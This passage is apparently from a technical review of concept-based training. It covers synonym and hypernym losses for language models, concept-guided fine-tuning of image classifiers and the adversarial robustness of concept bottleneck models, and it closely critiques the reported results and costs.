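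Some of the printed ratios are also wrong. For the ordinary model trained on news and tested on scientific abstracts, the paper's perplexities give 112.6/554.2, or 0.20, but the table lists 1.94. Recalculating the ratios gives ordinary models two more wins, for a total of four out of twelve. Three of concept training's eight remaining wins rely on the failed mixture model.

The other five belong to models trained by data augmentation, whose ratios are hard to interpret. All the augmented models have concept perplexities above 130,000. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so picking tokens at random would give a perplexity of about 128,000 for single-token synonyms. A ratio between two perplexities this large is weak evidence of whether a model has learned the concepts.

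Ordinary perplexity allows a fairer comparison because it measures the same thing for every model. The table gives the results for hypernyms (broader terms) on the six pairs whose training and test text do not overlap.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | Augmentation, prompted hypernyms | Augmentation, WordNet hypernyms | Concept loss, prompted hypernyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | News | 79.9 | 65.9 | 73.9 | 249.7 |
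| YouTube | Scientific abstracts | 83.9 | 54.4 | 69.5 | 198.3 |
| News | YouTube | 92.4 | 78.2 | 121.2 | 1,968.8 |
| News | Scientific abstracts | 54.3 | 46.9 | 70.0 | 1,021.3 |
| Scientific abstracts | YouTube | 103.7 | 118.7 | 105.7 | 349.2 |
| Scientific abstracts | News | 63.7 | 65.9 | 60.1 | 217.2 |

Augmentation with prompted hypernyms lowered perplexity by 14% to 35% in the four pairs that start from YouTube comments or news, but raised it in the two that start from scientific abstracts. The concept loss did worse than ordinary training in every pair, by a factor of 2 to 21. So any benefit here comes from changing the training text, not from the new loss.

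Synonym augmentation had the opposite pattern. It did worse than ordinary training after training on YouTube comments or news, and better after training on scientific abstracts. But Iyer and colleagues trained separate ordinary models, both by next-token prediction, for comparison with the synonym models and the hypernym models. After training on scientific abstracts, the ordinary model for the synonym comparison had a perplexity of 554 on such text, while the one for the hypernym comparison had 58. When two versions of the same baseline differ more than ninefold, a gain of 15% or even 35% from a single training run could easily be due to chance.

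### Which words to replace

In *Every Part Has Its Role*, Iyer and Shani (2026) repeated the augmentation experiments with new models and extended them to verbs and adjectives. They kept next-token prediction and left out the concept loss because augmentation had given more consistent results.

For "The tired coach ran home", they could replace the noun with "trainer", the verb with "hurried" or the adjective with "exhausted". In a fourth condition they augmented all three parts of speech. They combined these four conditions with the four sets of training text and with either synonyms or hypernyms. Each combination had three versions: replacements from a prompted model, replacements from WordNet, and a baseline that repeated the original sentences to match the amount of text. They trained one model for each version of each combination, which made 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 96 models, all starting from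 Llama-3-8B.

The effect on perplexity depended mainly on the training text:

| Training text | Average change in perplexity from augmentation |
|---|---|
| News | 5.5% better |
| Mixture | 2.5% worse |
| YouTube comments | 2.6% worse |
| Scientific abstracts | 8.2% worse |

Averaged over the four, augmentation made perplexity about 2% worse. No part of speech helped everywhere. After training on news, replacing adjectives with hypernyms lowered perplexity by 14.4%, and doing the same with verbs lowered it by 13.8%. On YouTube comments, verbs were the best single part of speech to replace, and replacing them with synonyms lowered perplexity by 12.6%. In the mixture, replacing adjectives with hypernyms lowered perplexity by 9.8%, but replacing them with synonyms raised it substantially.

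Bad replacements probably explain some of the harm. WordNet lists "bus" as a synonym for "coach", so the model may train on a sentence that calls a sports coach a bus. Augmenting all three parts of speech was the only condition that improved perplexity after training on scientific abstracts. This is unexpected because it replaces technical nouns too, and abstracts could suffer most from bad replacements, since technical terms have exact meanings and few real synonyms. But there was only one model per combination, so the result may be due to chance.

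These averages group the models by what they trained on, so they show that the same method can help with one kind of text and hurt with another. Unlike the cross-domain ratio, they do not isolate what happens when a model moves from familiar to unfamiliar text. The noun-only models reproduced the broad trends of the first study, but Iyer and Shani were both authors of that study, so an outside replication would still be useful.

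### Better on content words, slightly worse overall

Zhang and colleagues tested their summed loss on unfamiliar text by training models on either C4 or OpenWebText and measuring perplexity on the other. The concept-trained models predicted content words better than the original models and models trained only on next-token prediction, both on the collection they were trained on and on the other one.

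By contrast, concept training did not improve perplexity over all tokens. On familiar text, the concept-trained models were about level with the original models and 1 to 2 points worse than the models given next-token training. On the other collection, they were slightly worse than even the original models, and their perplexity kept rising as λ, the weight of the concept loss, increased.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how both can happen. If the average loss falls by 0.05 on content words, which carry most of the meaning and make up about 24% of tokens, and rises by 0.03 on all other tokens, the overall change is 0.24 × (−0.05) + 0.76 × 0.03 = +0.011. Perplexity over all tokens then rises by about 1%, even though the model predicts content words better.

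Zhang and colleagues consider this a good trade, since words such as "of" and "the" contribute less to the meaning of a sentence. That is reasonable for a model whose vectors are used to compare sentences, but a model that writes text must also predict words like these well. The gain on content words may not come from learning synonyms, since the weighted next-token control predicted content words even better on familiar text.

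More concept training did not always help. Averaged over the models, content-word perplexity fell steadily as λ rose, but in the Qwen models it levelled off at about λ = 0.5. In the Falcon models with concept sets from the embedding method, it began to rise at about the same value. Applying the concept loss to more than a quarter of the content words made little difference on unfamiliar text, and on familiar text the models began to overfit.

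The test is also mild, because C4 and OpenWebText are both collections of English web pages. Moving between them is a much smaller change than moving from YouTube comments to scientific abstracts. The results suggest that the improvement on content words is not limited to one collection, but they can't show how the models would perform on legal contracts or medical notes.

### Typos and reworded prompts

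None of these three language studies tests whether a model gives the same answer when someone misspells a word or rewords a question. This is surprising, because consistent answers to reworded questions are among the most natural benefits to expect from training on synonyms.

Concept training would not necessarily keep a network accurate when synonyms replace words in its input. A concept loss rewards a model for predicting "attached" as well as "placed", but it does not directly train the model to respond the same way after reading either word. Data augmentation comes closer to doing this, because it also trains the model on the words that follow each synonym. There is even less reason to expect a benefit for typos, since the concept sets contain no misspellings.

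A direct test would need few resources. Researchers could take questions that a model answers correctly, replace some of the words with synonyms that people have checked, and count how often the answer changes. Comparing models trained with a concept loss, with augmentation, with random synonyms and with next-token prediction alone would show whether learning synonyms makes answers more stable. Perplexity doesn't measure this stability, because a model can predict new text well on average and still change its answer when one word changes.

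### Penalising a concept the network should ignore

In image classification, the problem is often easier to see. If researchers know that a classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them, they can train it to stop relying on snow.

One way to do this uses a concept activation vector, which is a direction in a network's internal activations that corresponds to a concept. Researchers collect some pictures with snow and some without, record the activations at one layer, and fit a linear boundary between the two groups. The vector at right angles to the boundary points towards "more snow". The network's sensitivity to snow is then:

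sensitivity = gradient of the wolf score · snow vector

The gradient measures how the wolf score changes when each activation changes, and the dot product multiplies the gradient and the snow vector entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose the layer has only two activations, with a snow vector of (0.8, 0.6) and a gradient of (3, 1). The sensitivity is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3, so adding snow raises the wolf score. A training loss can penalise the square of the sensitivity, which is 9 here. If training changes the gradient to (1.5, −2), the sensitivity becomes 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, and a small step in the snow direction no longer affects the score.

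The method can handle properties that have no specific location in the picture, such as a colour cast or a drawing style. But someone has to name the concept first, and a network that stops using snow may start using pine trees instead. If nearly all the example pictures of snow contain wolves, the fitted direction will mix the two, and the penalty will make the network worse at recognising wolves.

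### Teaching a classifier where to look

Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, avoid having to list every misleading cue. Their method, CFT, tells a network which parts of a picture are worth using and penalises it for relying on anything else. It has four steps:

1. **List concepts for each class.** OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini proposes visible properties, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird.
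2. **Find them in pictures.** GroundedSAM, a system that outlines whatever a text prompt describes, looks for each concept in 30 images of the class. CFT discards concepts that appear in fewer than 15% of them. This left 1,852 concepts for 500 ImageNet classes, or just under four per class.
3. **Make a mask.** For each training image, CFT combines the outlines of all the concepts it finds into one region.
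4. **Adjust the network.** Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the network's prediction depends more on the region inside the mask and less on the rest.

For the last step, CFT measures how much the prediction depends on each patch of the image. It uses AttnLRP, which passes the predicted class's score backwards through the network and, at each layer, divides it among the inputs that contributed to it. Each patch ends up with a relevance between 0 and 1. This map of relevances depends on the network's weights, so training can change the map by changing the weights.

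The alignment loss has one part for patches inside the mask and one for patches outside it:

inside loss = −average of log(relevance)

outside loss = −average of log(1 − relevance)

alignment loss = 0.5 × inside loss + 1.2 × outside loss

The table shows an invented picture of a bird with four patches.

| Patch | In the mask? | Relevance before | Loss before | Relevance after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
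| Beak | yes | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Wing | yes | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Sky | no | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Grass | no | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The inside loss falls from 0.86 to 0.46 and the outside loss from 0.40 to 0.16, so the alignment loss falls from 0.91 to 0.43. Elisha and colleagues give the outside loss more weight in the alignment loss because they see reliance on misleading cues as the main problem to correct.

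A network could also produce perfect maps and forget how to classify. CFT therefore adds a classification loss:

total loss = 0.8 × alignment loss + 0.2 × classification loss

The classification loss rewards the network for giving a high probability to the class it already predicts, whether or not it is correct. This worked better on unfamiliar images than using the true labels. On the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, the Vision Transformer ViT-B scored 24.1% with its own predictions as targets and 21.4% with the true labels.

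The fine-tuning uses only 1,500 images, three for each of 500 classes. Filtering the concepts takes another 30 images per class, or 15,000 in total, and without it accuracy on ImageNet-A was about 2 points lower. Nobody has to label the concepts or draw the masks.

### Object outlines do nearly as well

Elisha and colleagues tested CFT on five sets of unfamiliar images: ImageNet-A; ObjectNet, which varies background, viewpoint and pose; ImageNet-R, which includes drawings and sculptures; ImageNet-Sketch; and SI-Score, a synthetic set that varies an object's location, rotation and size.

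The most informative comparison replaces the concept masks with outlines of the whole object and keeps everything else the same. These are the results for ViT-B:

| Test | Original | Object outlines | Concept masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 81.53% | 80.25% | 82.57% |
| ImageNet-A | 16.09% | 24.12% | 26.05% |
| ObjectNet | 35.12% | 41.70% | 42.29% |
| ImageNet-R | 33.81% | 35.95% | 36.69% |
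| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.47% | 36.01% | 36.28% |
| SI-Score, location | 33.36% | 38.13% | 38.60% |
| SI-Score, rotation | 39.18% | 46.31% | 46.82% |
| SI-Score, size | 55.65% | 61.40% | 61.94% |

CFT improved accuracy on every test, but training with object outlines instead of concept masks achieved most of the gains, including 8 of the 10 points on ImageNet-A and more than nine tenths of the gain on ObjectNet. Concept masks had a clearer advantage on ordinary ImageNet images, where they were 2.3 points ahead because training with object outlines lowered accuracy.

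Removing parts of the loss gives further evidence for this. In a separate set of runs, CFT scored 24.11% on ImageNet-A with the full loss, 24.10% without the reward for relying on the concepts, and 19.14% without the penalty for relying on other parts of the image. Removing the reward also made little difference on ObjectNet, but it lowered accuracy on drawings and sketches, by 2.0 points on ImageNet-R and 1.1 on ImageNet-Sketch. Those pictures often have little background, so there is less to gain from ignoring it, which would also explain why CFT's total gains on them are small.

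CFT merges the outlines of all the concepts into one mask, which limits how much the individual concepts could contribute. The network is trained to use the region containing the beak and wings, but not to tell them apart, so CFT could succeed without the network representing a beak separately. AligNet instead trained networks on which images people consider similar, without specifying which regions to use, so improvements on the same test can come from quite different kinds of learning.

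### How far the gains extend

Accuracy also improved on classes outside the 500 in the fine-tuning data. Averaged over four networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 7.3 points for the 500 classes and by 8.0 points for the rest. On ObjectNet the gains were 6.1 and 6.5 points. This is good evidence that the networks learned something general, such as relying less on backgrounds, and didn't just memorise what to look for in 500 classes. It doesn't show that they can recognise new kinds of object, because they had already learned all the classes in their original training.

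On drawings and sketches, the classes left out of the fine-tuning gained less. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by 4.5 points for the included classes and 2.5 for the others, and on ImageNet-Sketch by 2.4 and 0.8. This fits the results without the reward for concepts. A network that learns to ignore the background can do so for any class, while learning which parts identify a bird is less useful for recognising a guitar.

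CFT's lead over earlier methods is small. The closest is RobustViT, which fine-tunes a network with foreground masks. On SI-Score, ViT-B reached 39.15% accuracy with CFT and 39.02% with RobustViT when the object's location changed, and 52.15% and 51.69% when its rotation changed. Repeating CFT's main experiments with five different selections of classes gave standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.82 points on the other tests, so leads this small may not be real.

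The main results also have a problem. In them, ViT-B with CFT reaches 48.47% accuracy on ImageNet-R and 54.28% on ObjectNet, both about 12 points higher than in the comparison with object outlines. Four quite different networks also score within 0.4 points of one another on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, which is hard to believe because their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images ranges from 81.35% to 87.27%. Comparisons within a single experiment are safer evidence, and in those CFT still improves ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A by 8 to 10 points.

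CFT also depends on a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to choose relevant concepts. Elisha and colleagues deliberately allow concepts outside the object, such as water for a duck. That may help with typical photographs, but the cue fails when the duck is standing on a road. They also warn that the model's concepts may be imprecise or incomplete for medical scans and satellite images, and recommend using lists from experts instead. A change of hospital or camera can matter a great deal in those fields, but the experiments cover only everyday objects.

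## Does an explicit concept layer protect a network against adversarial changes?

A concept layer does not reliably protect an image classifier against adversarial perturbations. In a direct comparison from September 2026, it made one kind of attack less successful and another more successful. An attacker can also make the concept scores wrong while leaving the label correct, a failure that ordinary classifiers don't have.

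### From picture to concepts to label

A concept bottleneck model uses a neural network to turn a picture into concept scores, then a second, usually small, predictor to turn the scores into a label without seeing the picture. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea and showed how to build such a model from an ordinary network, by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that trains each unit to match its concept. Training needs a label for every concept, but the finished model predicts the scores itself.

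Their main example was a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. A smaller, invented model might tell blackbirds from crows by three attributes. Here it looks at a male blackbird whose yellow beak is in shadow:

| Concept | True value | Score | Concept loss | Weight towards "blackbird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
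| Yellow beak | 1 | 0.40 | 0.92 | +4 |
| Large body | 0 | 0.20 | 0.22 | −4 |

The predictor multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results and subtracts a constant, here 1. This gives 1.6 − 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which corresponds to a 45% probability of "blackbird", so the model predicts "crow". A person who can see the beak can correct the model by setting the beak score to 1, which raises the sum to 2.2 and the probability of "blackbird" to 90%.

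The joint loss combines the error in the label with the errors in the concepts:

total loss = task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

The task loss here is −log 0.45 = 0.80 and the concept losses add up to 1.19. With λ = 1 the total is 1.99, so the concepts matter more than the label. With λ = 0.01 it is 0.81, and the concepts hardly count. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

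- **Independent training** fits the label predictor to the true concept values, here 1, 1 and 0, and trains the concept network separately.
- **Sequential training** fits the concept network first and then trains the label predictor on its scores. The predictor can learn to rely less on a concept that the network often gets wrong.
- **Joint training** fits both parts at once with the total loss, so the network can also adjust its concept scores to improve the label.

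On the bird data, the joint model got 19.9% of species wrong, compared with 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential training and 17.5% for an ordinary network.

Corrections worked best with independent training, because its label predictor had learned from true concept values. On knee x-rays, where the ten concepts included bone spurs and narrowed joints, correcting two concepts cut the typical error in the severity grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. But for a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing the concept scores with the true values made the grades slightly less accurate. Its scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after, so a concept layer doesn't guarantee that the label depends on those concepts in the expected way.

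### Why a bottleneck might help, and why it might not

An explicit concept layer could make a network more robust because the label depends on only a few properties, which stay the same when irrelevant details change. A predictor that receives only wing colour, beak colour and size cannot directly use a snowy background. Koh and colleagues trained models on images in which each bird species was pasted onto its own kind of background, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. Bottleneck models misidentified the species in 48% to 50% of images, compared with 63% for an ordinary network. They warned that such gains depend on the concepts and on the kind of change.

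Adversarial changes, unlike random changes to the background, are chosen to make the network fail. The usual attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the pixels, within a limit small enough that people don't notice. Because the concept network reads all the pixels, its scores can be as easy to change as an ordinary network's label.

Suppose the blackbird's beak is in full view and scores 0.9. The sum is now 3.6 − 0.8 − 1 = 1.8, and the model correctly answers "blackbird". An attacker can change the answer by pushing the beak score below 0.45, or by making smaller changes to two scores, lowering "yellow beak" and raising "large body" by just over 0.225 each. The attacker could also erase "black wings", which has a weight of 0. The label would stay correct, but anyone who read the scores would think the bird's wings were some other colour.

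The scores can also carry information unrelated to the named concept, a problem called leakage that *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. The label may then depend on more than the few stable properties assumed in the argument for robustness.

### Wrong concepts under the right label

*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) studies attacks that change a model's predicted concepts but not its predicted label. In the paper's example, an altered x-ray makes the model predict large bone spurs without changing its severity grade, which might lead a doctor to recommend unnecessary treatment.

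The experiments used 500 test images each of handwritten digits, birds and knee x-rays, and skipped those the model had already misclassified. The table shows how often an attack removed a concept. For the x-rays, whose concepts are graded, a change of more than 2 counted as a removal. "Hybrid" training fits only the concept network for the first half of training and both parts of the model for the second half.

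| Training | Digits | Birds | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Joint, with adversarial training | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, with adversarial training | 18% | 23% | 1% |

Adversarial training alters each picture slightly to make the concept scores as wrong as possible, then trains the model to give the right scores for the altered version too. This helped a great deal, but on bird pictures the attack still removed almost a quarter of the concepts.

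Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint training did worst because its scores are more likely to reflect accidental correlations with the label. But in another x-ray test, where the attack tried to change all the concepts at once, sequential training did worse, with an average change of 1.06 compared with 0.57 for joint training.

An ordinary attack that did not target the concept scores removed at most 4% of the concepts, so a routine robustness test could miss this weakness. These results don't show that a bottleneck makes the label easier to attack, because the attacks had to leave the label unchanged and the experiments did not include a network without a bottleneck for comparison.

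### The same network with and without a concept layer

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with a bottleneck model built on the same underlying network. They tested both on computer-generated pictures of birds.

The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector, into a picture, and has a layer of 15 concepts halfway through. The researchers could therefore change a picture by shifting the latent vector or by changing the generator's concepts. In this study, an attack in "concept space" changes what the picture shows, not the bottleneck model's own scores, and both classifiers then receive the new picture.

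They kept only pictures on which the two classifiers agreed and counted the shared answer as correct, so both began at 100%. These are their accuracies under attack:

| What the attack changed | Size limit | Ordinary network | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent vector | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

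Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck filters out some irrelevant variation but also gives attackers a new target. They describe the attacks as a stress test, not a head-to-head comparison. The percentages would fit a sample of 200 pictures, the number used in their other tests. If that was the sample size, the 3-point gap in the last row is only six pictures.

The bottleneck model's advantage against latent changes disappeared when the changes were random. The smallest random shift changed its answer for 31.4% of pictures, compared with 27.1% for the ordinary network. Switching five random concepts changed 80.1% of the bottleneck model's answers and 77.7% of the ordinary network's. Of the nine settings tested, only the five-concept switch showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

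A third test, randomised smoothing, also favoured the ordinary network. This method classifies many noisy versions of a picture and takes the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, provably no change below a certain size can alter that answer. With a medium level of noise in the latent vector, this guaranteed size averaged 0.103 for the ordinary network and 0.092 for the bottleneck model.

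For the latent vector, the bottleneck model did better under attack, but the ordinary network had the better guarantee. This may be because the attack follows gradients, and the concept layer makes gradients less useful for finding pictures the model misclassifies but does not remove those pictures. Attacks that do not use gradients could test this.

Counting every changed answer as a failure is also questionable, because a good classifier may be right to name another species when the generator gives a bird different wings and a different beak. Even a medium-sized random shift of the latent vector changed 2.1 of the 15 concepts on average, so those pictures did not always show the same bird. This scoring could therefore penalize a bottleneck model for responding properly to concepts.

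The result also depends on the task and the underlying network. With ten easily distinguished categories, small changes hardly ever altered either model's answers. When the researchers added ten similar categories, a medium latent shift changed 6.1% of the ResNet-50 bottleneck's answers and 8.0% of the ordinary network's. With DenseNet-161 as the underlying network, the shift changed more of the bottleneck's answers (10.0%) than the ordinary network's (6.7%). This reversal weakens the researchers' suggestion that bottlenecks are particularly useful for telling similar classes apart.

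### How far the scores have to move

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calculated how far a model's concept scores must move before the label changes. For a predictor that adds up weighted scores, the distance to a rival label is:

distance = lead over the rival / length of the difference between the two labels' weight vectors

For the blackbird with its beak in view, the lead is 1.8 and the weights are 0, +4 and −4. The length of the weight vector is √(0² + 4² + 4²) = 5.66, so the distance is 1.8 / 5.66 = 0.32. Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, adds a loss of −log(1 + distance²), which rewards the model for a larger distance. The experiments used 15 bird species and 312 attributes.

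| Weight of the added loss | Accuracy | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.3 |
| 0.1 | 61.6% | 4,250 |
| 1 | 46.0% | 36.8 million |

SPECTRA kept accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline in a setting where the distance was 14.3. In the setting where the distance reached 4,250, accuracy fell by more than 10 points. The abstract combines results from these two settings, reporting a rise in distance from 0.46 to over 4,200 together with the 2.2% figure.

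The larger distances also cannot measure how far a correctly classified bird's scores are from the nearest wrong answer. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of 312 scores are at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the nearest wrong answer were 4,250 away, no possible set of scores could change the bird's label. The model would then give every bird that label and could not reach 61.6% accuracy on 15 species.

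Even 14.3 is too large to be typical. Any path between two correctly classified birds of different species must cross a boundary between labels, so their distances to the nearest boundary cannot add up to more than 17.7. The main attack formula may have inflated the figure, because it requires the new label to beat every other label by the same margin, which can take a much larger change than overtaking the correct label.

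SPECTRA also calculates its added loss from the true concept values, so this loss trains only the label predictor and does not teach the concept network to resist changes to the picture. Sridhar argues that a larger distance in concept space makes attacks on pixels harder too. If the concept scores can move by at most L per unit of change in the pixels, an attack must change the pixels by at least the distance divided by L. But if L is large, a tiny change may still be enough. Sridhar did not compare the bottleneck with an ordinary network, so the study offers little evidence about whether a concept layer helps or harms robustness.

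### Attributes that can correct one another

A bottleneck could be more robust if it had enough attributes to outvote a wrong one. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, developed this idea. Their starting point is a bottleneck model that considers every possible combination of attributes:

label probability = Σ (probability of the combination × probability of the label given that combination)

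A neural network estimates the probability of each attribute from the picture. A probabilistic circuit, which models how often attributes and labels occur together, gives the probability of each label given the attributes. Chen and Zhao proved that, if the attributes are independent given the picture, an attack on the network cannot change the label probabilities by more than it changes the attribute probabilities, so the circuit adds no weakness. But this result does not protect the label predictions if the network itself is easy to fool, and strong attacks cut its accuracy on the targeted attribute to nearly zero.

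The improved version, RNPC, also counts attribute combinations close to a label's usual one. Suppose a no-entry sign should be red, round and marked with a slash, and the network gives each attribute a probability of 0.95. The full combination then has a probability of 0.95³ ≈ 0.86. If an attack lowers the probability of "red" to 0.10, this falls to 0.09, and most of the probability moves to a round sign of another colour with a slash. The original model may then choose a different label. RNPC counts every combination with at most one wrong attribute, and their total probability falls only from 0.99 to 0.91.

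The number of errors it can tolerate depends on how different the labels are:

tolerated errors = (smallest number of attributes that differ between two labels − 1) / 2, rounded down

Error-correcting codes use the same rule. In one test, the model had to add five digits shown in a picture. The researchers chose the combinations so that any two with different sums differed in all five digits, which let RNPC tolerate two errors. Under a strong attack on one digit, RNPC's accuracy stayed above 80%, while the original model's fell below 40%. The advantage shrank when the attack hit more digits than RNPC could tolerate.

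Real categories are rarely so far apart. If two bird species differ only in beak colour and size, the formula gives a tolerance of zero errors. Attributes can also fail together. In one set of traffic signs, every diamond-shaped sign was white, and an attack on one attribute made the models worse at recognising others. Adversarial training reduced this effect and made the models more robust.

RNPC can also be too tolerant of errors. When Chen and Zhao let it accept five errors out of five, its accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack, because it no longer used the picture. The attacks in their main tests targeted attributes, and an attack aimed directly at the final label might do more damage. The comparisons covered only other bottleneck models.

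### Tampering with the model itself

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) considered an attacker who can alter the model or its training. They focused on prototype networks, which classify a picture by comparing its parts with stored examples. For example, a user might see that the model chose a species because the wing resembled one in a training photograph.

Researchers replaced the stored examples with parts of car pictures, and the network still identified bird species with 85% accuracy. It relied on similarities between internal vectors, which need not correspond to anything a person would see. The researchers also planted backdoors, hidden patterns that change the network's answer when they appear in a picture. In a classifier for skin cancer, they could make the displayed explanation hide the pattern that had changed the diagnosis.

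Baniecki and Biecek argue that concept bottlenecks resist the swapping of examples because their training is stricter and requires each score to match a labelled concept, which leaves no stored picture to replace. This is an advantage over prototype networks, but it does not make the scores harder to change by altering a few pixels. It also would not necessarily stop an attacker who could falsify the concept labels before training.

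### Why the studies disagree

Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Rasheed and colleagues found bottlenecks, especially sequentially trained ones, more accurate than ordinary networks under weak and moderate attacks. Sinha and colleagues found the concepts easy to change. Both can be true of the same model, because an attack can change the concepts without changing the label. If an attack removes "black wings" from the concepts predicted for a blackbird but the model still labels the bird correctly, a researcher who checks only the label will count the attack as a failure.

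The studies also gave their attackers different powers and compared different models:

| Study | What the attacker changes | What the researchers measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Pixels | Concept scores, with the label unchanged | Other bottleneck models |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues | The generator's latent vector or concepts | The label | An ordinary network |
| Sridhar | Concept scores | Distance to a different label | The same model without the defence |
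| Chen and Zhao | Pixels, to mislead the attribute network | The label | Other bottleneck models |

Only Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared a bottleneck with an ordinary network, and they did not attack pixels. The pixel attacks by Sinha and colleagues and by Chen and Zhao show how to improve a bottleneck, but not whether adding one makes a network more robust.

Protection also depends on the dataset. Digits with widely separated combinations of concepts leave room to correct an error, while similar bird species may leave none. Koh and colleagues also gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, set by majority vote. A network can therefore learn to predict "black wings" by recognising a crow from its beak, and an attack that disguises the beak could change both the wing and species scores.

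A fairer test would compare an ordinary network with a concept bottleneck network trained on the same photographs, each with and without adversarial training. Attacks on their final labels would use the same limit on pixel changes. Separate attacks on the bottleneck's concepts would show how often its label is correct but the concepts meant to explain it are wrong.

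## Is concept training worth its cost compared with the alternatives?

For most uses, a simpler method does as well or better. A concept loss lengthens training only slightly and usually raises test scores by a point or two, but giving the same words more weight in ordinary training helped about as much on science questions and sentiment. Contrastive fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on how similar its sentence vectors are, raised agreement with human ratings by 31 points, whereas Zhang and colleagues gained 1.6 points from their concept loss.

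### Training time

Zhang and colleagues needed half an hour to two hours per model, on one A6000 workstation card, to make five passes through 8,000 sequences. They cut each sequence off at 256 tokens, so a training set had at most about 2 million tokens. C4 sequences averaged only 190 tokens, so the C4 training set was nearer 1.5 million.

The method may need less data than 8,000 fully labelled sequences, since the gain on similarity tests levelled off with 2,000 sequences, or with one supervised word per sequence. The saving would matter more for labelling than for training time. At 47 content words per sequence, 8,000 sequences require about 374,000 concept sets, and the prompting method sends a separate request to an instruction-following model for each set. Supervising one word per sequence would reduce this to 8,000 sets, and also using a quarter of the sequences would reduce it to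 2,000. But Zhang and colleagues varied the two amounts separately, so nobody knows whether the gain would remain if both were reduced.

Conceptizer's training runs were much longer. Zheng and Shani used one H100, a data-centre card, for 7 to 9 hours with the smallest models and about 20 hours with Llama 8B, and each run covered roughly 190 million tokens. The concept loss accounts for little of this time, because Conceptizer took only 5% to 8% longer than next-token training on the same text for the smallest models and 1% to 4% longer for the others. With either method, the finished model takes no more compute to run than before.

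### Millions of requests for synonyms

Generating Conceptizer's labels took far more work than computing its loss. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct produced five lists of suggestions for each of the 2.33 million word occurrences, about 11.6 million responses in all. The judge, gpt-oss-120B, assessed each occurrence three times at high reasoning effort, which added 7 million. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was given the words without their sentences, so it contributed fewer than a million. The total is about 19.5 million responses from models with at least 70 billion weights. Zheng and Shani report the hours spent on training but not on labelling.

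Most of the labels were never used in training. Llama had 298,406 concept targets, about 13% of the labelled occurrences, mainly because its tokenizer splits most of the labelled words into pieces. That is 65 responses for every target. Falcon 3 keeps more words whole and had 475,558 targets. All nine models used the same labels, which spreads the cost, and Zheng and Shani have published them. Others could therefore train on the same English text without paying for labels again, but a new language or specialised field would need new ones.

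The labels also contain mistakes. Conceptizer keeps any word that at least one of the judge's three runs accepts, so "protection" counts as an acceptable replacement for all 25 occurrences of "safety". A majority rule would have accepted it for 22. The other three occurrences are about requirements for safety or for safety assessment, and a "protection assessment" is not a safety assessment. "Care" also entered the sun example because one run accepted it. Zhang and colleagues had people spot-check their concept sets, and Zheng and Shani list examples of wrong targets, but neither study gives an error rate.

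### Labels for pictures

Concept bottleneck models traditionally rely on people for their labels. The bird data that Koh and colleagues used has 11,788 photographs and 112 attributes, which requires about 1.3 million yes-or-no judgements. At one per second, one person would need about 370 hours to make them.

Labelling each species once would take only 22,400 judgements and produce much the same kind of label as the majority votes Koh and colleagues used. Such labels contain fewer careless errors, but they are wrong for any bird that does not look typical of its species, such as a young bird or one whose beak is hidden.

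A language model can propose concepts and another network can find them in images, as in the fine-tuning method of Elisha and colleagues. This replaces the human labour, but someone still has to filter out concepts that the language model gets wrong or the second network cannot find. Their filter needed ten times as many images as the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with outlines of whole objects gave most of the same gain without a list of concepts.

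### Worse prediction of ordinary text

A language model trained on more text usually gets better at predicting similar text, but concept training reduces that improvement. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the improvement was 1 to 2 perplexity points smaller over all tokens.

For the smallest Llama model, Zheng and Shani report a perplexity of 17.85 after next-token training and 19.31 with Conceptizer. Conceptizer therefore raises the average loss per token by log(19.31/17.85) = 0.079, so the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 8% lower. Next-token training had the lowest overall perplexity for all nine models.

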